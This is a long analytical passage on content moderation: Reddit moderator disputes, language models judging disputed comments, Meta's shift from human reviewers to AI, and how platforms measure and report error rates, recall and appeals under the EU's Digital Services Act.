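The review band works only if reviewers are good at judging the comments in it, and these are the comments on which people disagree most. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of logs from 24 Reddit communities, where volunteers moderate with the help of bots. Of 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, 13.5% were part of disputes in which two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same item.

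In many disputes a person was correcting a bot. When a bot acted first, it removed the comment 95% of the time. One bot deleted a joke about body fat because the writer called himself a "europoor", a word on its racism list. Another deleted a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". The paper reports that 46% of disputed decisions were in cases involving a bot, but also that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a person. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the share of disputes between people is uncertain.

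In 11,587 pairs where one moderator overruled another, the one who reversed the decision had on average 51 days more experience. Alipour and colleagues read this as experts correcting novices, but 51 days is a small difference and a longer-serving moderator can also be wrong. Among comments with a recorded reason, trolling made up nearly 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the others. Suicide made up 1.5% of the disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones, so posts about self-harm seem to be hard for people as well as software to judge.

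These communities chose to publish their logs, most discuss politics or other controversial subjects, and each has its own rules. Professional reviewers who share one detailed rulebook may agree more often, but they are still unlikely to be right about 90% of borderline comments. If they are right 70% of the time, they catch 2,800 of the 4,000 violations in the band and wrongly remove about 2,820 permitted comments.

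One remedy is to ask two reviewers and call in a third when they disagree. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Wrongful removals in the band fall from about 940 to about 260, but the number of readings more than doubles, from 13,405 to about 29,200. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 78.4% of the time. The gain is smaller when reviewers share a misunderstanding, as both reviewers of the wampum belt post apparently did. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones.

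### Language models on the disputed comments

The same researchers tested whether language models could settle these cases. They took 1,000 items from each community, half of them disputed, and gave six models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini Flash and versions of Llama and Qwen, the community's description, its rules and the comment. They treated the last moderator's decision as correct and scored the models with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two possible decisions, then averages the two results. Half of the items had ended in removal, so random guessing would score about 0.50.

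The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.59 on disputes that involved a bot. On disputes between people it scored about 0.51, which is hardly better than guessing.

Alipour and colleagues conclude that better models may not be enough, because these cases are intrinsically hard. Their evidence only partly supports this. When two moderators disagreed, a model that sided with the first was counted as wrong, even though the last decision may not be the right one. The models were also less advanced than current ones and saw only the comment, without the conversation around it. They scored poorly on undisputed decisions too, which suggests that the comment alone often didn't explain what the moderators did. The results are a good reason not to let a model judge disputed comments without context, but they don't show how a newer model would do with the whole thread.

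### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta is moving much of its review work to language models. In May 2025, according to the public radio station WYSU (2025), the company said the models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas". In March 2026, it announced that it would introduce more advanced systems over the next few years, each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside firms (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one firm that has supplied human moderators.

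In Meta's early results, the new system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. But the published examples covered solicitation, scams, impersonation and stolen accounts, not hate speech or harassment, where the same word can be an insult or a greeting. Meta also said the system had expanded from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online, but it did not report the system's accuracy in each language.

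The change went faster than "the next few years" suggested. By June, language models were already handling about half of review requests. Reports differ on what Meta's goal of 90% by the end of 2026 covers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, takes it to mean that AI will soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, limits it to some categories of violation. Both rely on the Financial Times. The difference matters because automating 90% of spam reviews is much less risky than automating 90% of harassment reviews.

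### What Meta's comparison leaves out

Meta defends the change with its test figures of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. In a statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, it presented the 13% figure as an average "when enforcing against violating content". Both would be real improvements, and they may be all that a platform needs to know about spam or obvious threats, but they leave out most of what matters for borderline comments.

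Meta has not said what share of the mistakes came from hard cases. Suppose people and a model each judge the same 10,000 comments, 1,000 of which are hard.

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 easy comments | 180 (2%) | 81 (0.9%) |
| 1,000 hard comments | 120 (12%) | 180 (18%) |
| All 10,000 | 300 | 261 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on the hard comments. Meta's average could equally come from a model that is better both overall and on the hard comments. A model with a similar average could also do worse in one language or on one group's speech.

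Meta also hasn't published the error rates, so a 13% reduction could mean going from 100 mistakes per 1,000 decisions to 87, or from 10 to 8.7. It's unclear whether "mistakes" means only wrongful removals.

The comparison would be unfair if people and models judged different comments. As models take over the easy comments, people are left with the hard ones, and their error rate rises even if they work as well as before. Having both judge the same random sample would avoid this, but Meta has not said whether it did so.

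Someone also has to decide which answers on the test are correct. According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the same reviewers supplied the correct answers, a model would score higher for repeating their mistakes. If specialists supplied them, outsiders would need to know how many there were and which languages they spoke.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta had been using Google's Gemini but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The 13% and 10% that Meta gave the Financial Times in June are the same figures it attributed to its "latest tests" in November.

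Human reviewers and a model can have the same overall error rate but affect people differently. If 100 friendly greetings containing "queer" go to many different reviewers, each of whom misjudges one in five, 20 people lose their comments and may get a better reviewer on appeal. A model that wrongly treats the word as toxic may delete all 100, and an appeal to the same model will probably fail. Meta's promise that people will decide appeals over disabled accounts doesn't cover deleted comments.

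### What employees and outsiders report

In June, an insider cited by The Decoder said that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. In November, employees who spoke to the Guardian described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, according to Harrison Dupré. One tried to contact particular teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said that fixing a wrongful removal had become much harder, even for users who knew someone at Meta.

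These are a few anonymous accounts from people whose colleagues have lost their jobs, and they can't establish an error rate. But they are relevant to the two-threshold design, which depends on people to review uncertain cases. If Meta cuts the teams that handle difficult cases faster than the models get better at recognising them, comments between the two thresholds will get whatever default the software applies.

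Public mistakes are weaker evidence than they appear. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually high activity and the next day said its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. If the second explanation is correct, the language models that review content didn't cause the suspension.

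Wallace also describes a dispute in Brazil, where President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its reach before the election. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. It told the electoral court that its measures included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta can evidently provide fast human review for a few important accounts, but it has not promised this to ordinary users.

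### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board has broadly welcomed Meta's plan. It expects language models to find more violations, remove less speech by mistake, explain decisions better and spare reviewers some of the worst material. But in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board called for more data and assessment, publication of the findings, and independent oversight during the transition. It also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

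On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry that will produce guidance for the whole industry. It asked for public comments on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, and how to test and audit them. It also asked how a system should decide which cases go to people, and how users should learn about decisions and appeal them. The inquiry also covers languages with little training data, where Meta's older classifiers did badly.

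The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to ask for the company's unpublished error rates on hard comments. Whether others can check those rates will depend on what the Board can include in its report.

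## Counting errors and correcting them

Most people never complain when a platform removes their comments. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the European Union appealed fewer than one in ten removals of their posts and comments, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). A platform therefore has to check undisputed decisions to find out how often it is wrong.

### Checking removed comments

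The usual method is to draw a random sample of removed comments and have trained reviewers apply the rule again. Suppose the platform expects about 10% of its removals to be wrong and wants an estimate that falls within two percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. It needs to check

1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 865 removals.

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and corresponds to 95% confidence. The platform's size hardly affects the sample it needs, so a forum that removes 50,000 comments a month needs about as large a sample as Facebook does. But a platform that wants a separate figure for each language needs to sample 865 removals in each. With only 100, the margin of error is about six points, too wide to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 15%.

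Reviewers' own mistakes inflate the result. If 10% of removals are wrong and reviewers judge 90% of comments correctly, they will call

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%

of the removals wrong. Taking the majority view of three independent reviewers, who would be right 97.2% of the time, brings the estimate down to about 12%. The reviewers should see the conversation and apply the rule in force on the day of the removal. They should not see the classifier's score or the original decision, which could sway them.

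Reviewers can also record what kind of comment each wrongful removal was. In the example of a million comments, the high threshold leads to 4,495 removals, of which 495 are wrong, including 150 supportive comments. A sample of 865 removals would contain about 95 wrongful ones, including about 29 supportive comments. The platform could then track each month how many supportive comments it wrongly removes. To learn what share of all supportive comments it removes, it also has to estimate how many stay up, for example by having people read a random sample of comments that contain a slur or the words "called me".

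### Finding missed comments

Misses are harder to count because they are scattered among a huge number of harmless comments. In early 2025, Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up about 0.07% of views on Facebook. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 views would include about seven of bullying or harassment. A platform that finds seven can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.03% and 0.14%. To estimate the rate to within 10% of its true value, it would have to label about 550,000 views.

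A platform can find more violations with the same number of labels if it samples most heavily from comments that the classifier scores as more likely to break the rules. With the high threshold, 995,505 of the million comments stay up, and 6,000 of those break the rules. Suppose reviewers have time to label 5,000 of the comments that stay up, and the platform divides these comments into three bands by score.

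| Score band | Comments left up | Sampled | Violations in the sample | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two thresholds | 13,405 | 1,000 | 298 | 3,995 |
| Just below the low threshold | 50,000 | 1,500 | 45 | 1,500 |
| All lower scores | 932,100 | 2,500 | 1 | 373 |
| Total | 995,505 | 5,000 | 344 | 5,868 |

For each band, the platform multiplies the share of violations in the sample by the number of comments in the band. Adding the bands gives 5,868 missed violations. The software removed 4,000, so the estimated recall is

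4,000 / (4,000 + 5,868) ≈ 41%,

close to the true 40%. With this method, the estimate would usually fall between 36% and 45%. A simple random sample of 5,000 would contain only about 30 violations, and the estimate could fall anywhere from 33% to 51%.

Skipping the multiplication would greatly overstate how many violations stay up. They make up 6.9% of the labelled comments but only 0.6% of the comments left up, because the platform deliberately labelled more comments where violations were common.

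The estimate is least reliable in the lowest band, where the single violation found counts as 373. If reviewers had found three, the estimate of missed violations would have risen to about 6,600. This band also matters most for implicit hate, because 1,400 of the 2,000 implicitly hateful comments in the example score below the low threshold. A platform can improve the estimate by using a second signal, such as a user's report or another model's classification, to move suspicious comments into a band that it samples more heavily. The method still works as long as the platform knows how likely it was to pick each comment for review.

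### Meta's precision figures

Meta published its first global precision figures for the third quarter of 2025, reporting more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, the averages were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram improved more, from up to 13 wrongful removals in every 100 to about eight.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Meta did not say how long the period was. A quarterly average can hide such an episode. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 comments a day, 100 of them wrongly, and a bug adds another 100 wrongful removals a day for three days. Precision over the 90 days falls only from 90% to 89.7%, although the platform wrongly removes 300 more comments.

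The precision figure, like Meta's averages for its language models, can hide differences between kinds of content. Hateful conduct made up about 4% of the posts and comments Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, while spam made up 46%. If Meta's global figure covers a similar mix, precision could be 60% for hateful conduct and still average 91% overall, provided it was a little over 92% for everything else. Meta doesn't break the figure down by rule, so nobody outside the company can tell how often it wrongly removes comments as hate speech, let alone how often it removes supportive ones.

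Recall is missing too. For hateful conduct, Meta publishes prevalence, along with how much content it acted on, how much of that users appealed and how much it restored. It also publishes the proactive rate, the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before anyone reported it. This is easy to mistake for recall. If 10,000 comments break the rules, the software finds 100 and no user report leads to a removal, the proactive rate is 100% and recall is 1%.

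None of these measures counts harm that the rules no longer forbid, which was SMEX's objection to Meta's 2025 figures. A platform can track that harm by asking reviewers a second question about each sampled comment, such as whether it attacks someone for who they are, even if the rules allow it. If the number of violations falls but the number of attacks doesn't, the platform has narrowed its rules without reducing the abuse.

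### How retraining reviewers changed prevalence

Meta estimates prevalence from labelled samples of views, so the result depends on how the labellers apply the rules. The table lists the changes in prevalence that Meta has singled out since mid-2025. The figures are percentages of views.

| Period | Change | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | Nudity and graphic violence rose on both platforms, and bullying rose on Facebook | Largely reviewer training and changes to the review process |
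| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Graphic violence on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and changes to the review process |
| First half of 2026 | Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Language models that closed gaps in enforcement |
| First half of 2026 | Graphic violence rose by about 0.05 points on both platforms | Events in the world |

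In this list, Meta credits its software for every fall and blames retraining or outside events for every rise. Any of these explanations could be right, but outsiders cannot check them.

Retraining reviewers can easily have an effect of this size. Suppose 100,000 views contain 100 violations and reviewers recognise 65 of them, so measured prevalence is 0.065%. If retrained reviewers recognise all 100, it rises to 0.10%, although users see the same content as before and only the earlier undercount has been corrected. But the same rise would occur if there were only 65 violations and the retrained reviewers had started marking 35 permitted views as violations, which would make the new figure too high.

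A platform can tell the two apart by having specialists check the comments where the old and new labels differ. It can also have the retrained reviewers relabel part of the previous quarter's sample and publish both results. Without this comparison, Meta's 2025 figures can't show whether bullying on Facebook became more common. If the newer labels are more accurate, Meta was underestimating bullying in early 2025, when it reported that prevalence was largely stable after it loosened enforcement.

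In March 2026, Meta announced that it would change how it labels its samples again, using AI to help measure prevalence from its next reports onward. This could make much larger samples affordable. But if the model that labels the samples is similar to the one that removes comments, it will probably miss the same implicit hate, and the figures will leave out the harm that both miss. People need to keep labelling some of the sample, including some comments that the model labels harmless.

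### The EU's common template

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderation reports every six months, including error rates for their automated systems. The formats used to vary widely. In July 2025, the EU introduced a common machine-readable template, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The first reports to use it were published in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025.

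The template asks for accuracy, precision and recall, both overall and for each of the EU's 24 official languages. This should reveal whether software works worse in Estonian than in Spanish. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight platforms and found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. (The paper contradicts itself about LinkedIn, crediting it with 22 languages in one place and with figures by country in another.)

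Figures by country are a poor substitute because an average for Germany mixes German with the Turkish and Arabic that many people there speak. Even full compliance would leave out Turkish and Arabic because they are not official EU languages.

The table gives the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. The last column is a calculation from the other three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of checked items that broke the rules |
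|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

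Facebook can be 100% accurate, after rounding, and still miss nearly half of all violations, because violations are so rare. The last column comes from the same relationship. With accuracy A, precision P and recall R, the violating share of the checked items is

(1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P].

The top is the share of all items the software misjudged. The bottom is the number of misses and wrongful flags per violating item.

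The results suggest that the platforms measured different things. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube seem to have used something close to ordinary traffic, where violations are rare, while nearly everything TikTok checked broke its rules. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's software dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review in the same period. TikTok's recall is the same number, so TikTok apparently calculated recall as the share of the violations it caught that software handled alone. Violations that nobody caught would not lower that figure.

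TikTok's 93.8% therefore doesn't show that its software finds more abuse than Facebook's. Facebook may look worse only because it answered the harder question. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is hard to believe at face value, and Trujillo and colleagues don't explain it. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of decisions, since precision and recall that high would give an accuracy of at least 89%. Snapchat may have averaged figures from different countries.

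The template also mixes all kinds of content together, so a recall of 52% could combine excellent detection of spam with poor detection of hate speech. Better categories would help, but platforms don't always use the ones they have. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that platforms filed about 240 million moderation decisions under "other" in those six months, including 70% of Facebook's decisions.

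The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) said that people could now check platforms' reports against the EU's public database, where platforms must record each decision. Trujillo and colleagues tried this with 630 million records. Facebook reported 172 million actions taken under its own rules without a user's notice, fairly close to the 184 million in the database. YouTube reported 30 million such actions, excluding ads, but only 170,000 appeared in the database. X reported 21 million, but none appeared. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no database records as fully automated. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the database to find out which errors software made. *Trading nuance for scale* adds that platforms need not record the language of moderated content in the database.

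### Notices and appeals

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to tell users when they remove or restrict a post and to cite the specific law or rule, which helps people appeal. The woman on the tram is more likely to explain that she was quoting someone if the notice names the rule on slurs.

Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU show how appeals turned out in the first half of 2025.

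| Action | Number | Share taken by software | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed for nudity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Removed under the rule on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,042 | 68% | 20,069 | 27% |
| Removed for hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Removed for bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
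| Demoted for hateful conduct | 48,115 | Nearly 100% | 9,516 | 46% |

Appeals succeeded most often where software had made nearly all the decisions, except for spam, where software made 99% of removals but only 27% of appeals succeeded. Where people had made many of the decisions, as with hateful conduct and bullying, appeals usually failed. People may have made fewer mistakes, or the second reviewer may have repeated the first one's mistake, as happened with the wampum belt. Meta could find out by having specialists judge a random sample of the rejected appeals without knowing the earlier decisions.

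Successful appeals give only a rough minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Facebook restored about 3.3% of the posts and comments it removed in that half-year. If roughly 10% of those removals were wrong, as its global figure for the following quarter suggests, about two out of three mistakes were never corrected. A low number of appeals can also mean that few people noticed the moderation. In the EU in the second half of 2025, TikTok received about one complaint for every 21 moderation decisions and Pinterest about one for every 540, according to the Danish centre's figures. Pinterest often limits who can see a post instead of deleting it, and typically does so about a year after the user posted it, so many users may never find out.

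Meta also published, for each language, the share of automated removals on Facebook that it later reversed. It ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. A high rate could mean that the software does badly in a language, or that its speakers appeal more often and have their appeals judged more fairly. Meta cautions that some restored posts had not been removed in error and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored. Its overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, which on its own gives far too favourable a picture. That figure is lower than the rate for any single language on Facebook, apparently because it covers more than posts and comments.

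People who report a comment can appeal as well. Facebook users in the EU appealed 1.9 million decisions to leave reported posts and comments up, and Facebook removed about 190,000 (10%) of those items. Authors who appealed a removal succeeded 35% of the time. This gap may exist only because many reports are unfounded, but an outside body has found that Facebook often leaves up hate speech that breaks its rules.

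### What an outside body found

Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act. Anyone in the EU can ask it to review a decision by Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube or Pinterest for free. It checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules, taking human rights into account. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026.

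It reviewed 1,433 cases in which a platform had left up content reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of them, or 70%. The rate of disagreement was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. It also reviewed 77 removals for hate speech and disagreed with 35, or 45%. With so few removals, the 45% figure could be off by about 11 points either way by chance.

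The Centre applies the platforms' own rules, so it considers these cases enforcement errors rather than policy gaps. The nonprofit Vigilia Tech, for example, disputed Meta's handling of hundreds of racist Instagram comments about a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules still forbid. The Centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes and disagreed with Meta every time.

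The 70% covers only the cases sent to the Centre, so it is not an error rate for all reported hate speech. Suppose a platform leaves up 100,000 reported comments and is wrong about 5,000 of them. If campaigners send the Centre 1,433 of the worst, it could easily find 1,006 errors among them, although the platform was right 95% of the time. In practice, three campaign organisations from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 disputes about content left up that the Centre reviewed, counting all rules and not only hate speech. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the Slovak group's cases and 64% of the Polish group's, so the result depends partly on who sends the cases.

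The comparison between 70% and 45% is weak for the same reason. A person who appeals the removal of her own comment usually hasn't picked the clearest case out of thousands. The Centre also needs the platform to send it the removed content, and the platform didn't in about two-thirds of the disputes over removals. The Centre decides those cases for the user by default, and the 45% excludes them. The figures also don't separate software's decisions from those of human reviewers, so they measure the whole system of classifiers, reviewers and appeals.

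The results still show that a user who appeals within the platform and loses may well have been right. TikTok suspended one Romanian user's account over a supposedly hateful post. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted its decision. But platforms don't have to comply. Of its more than 1,000 decisions for the three organisations, the Centre knows of only a handful that a platform has carried out. Its decisions took 65 days on average, by which time most people who will read a comment have already read it. YouTube also maintains that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover comments.

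### Correcting the cause

Moderation software tends to repeat its mistakes, so a platform that corrects one error should look for others like it. When it learns that it wrongly removed the tram comment, it should find other removed comments that quote a slur, restore them and cancel any penalties. When it learns that it missed a comparison of a footballer to a monkey, it should search for similar comments under posts about the same match. Several of the comments that Vigilia Tech disputed were still on Instagram after the Centre ruled on them.

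The right fix depends on which tool failed. With Meta's matching software, one wrong entry in the list of known violations can cause thousands of wrongful removals. Meta says it reviews an entry again if it leads to an unusual number of removals or successful appeals. If a classifier shows similar problems, Meta has people label a sample of its recent decisions, or withdraws it if it has clearly broken down.

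Platforms can catch some errors before a new system removes any comments. Meta runs a new classifier without letting it act, records what it would have done, and has people check the results. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes a similar check, in which people review a sample of a new system's decisions one by one. A check limited to what the system flags will reveal wrongful removals but not the harmful comments it misses. To find those, the platform also needs to check a sample of comments the new system would leave up, especially those the old system would have removed.

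Corrected decisions are useful training examples, but those from appeals are biased toward people who understood the notice, knew how to appeal and thought it worth the trouble. If a platform trains its software only on those, it may learn to spare confident, experienced users and keep wrongly deleting comments by everyone else. Errors found in the random samples don't have this bias.

Appeals are better for detecting a sudden rise in errors than for measuring the error rate. If a platform normally restores about 33 comments a day after appeals, the number will usually vary by chance between about 22 and 44, so the platform should notice within days if a bug doubles wrongful removals. This doesn't work for comments that software hides without telling the writer, because people can't appeal a decision they don't know about.
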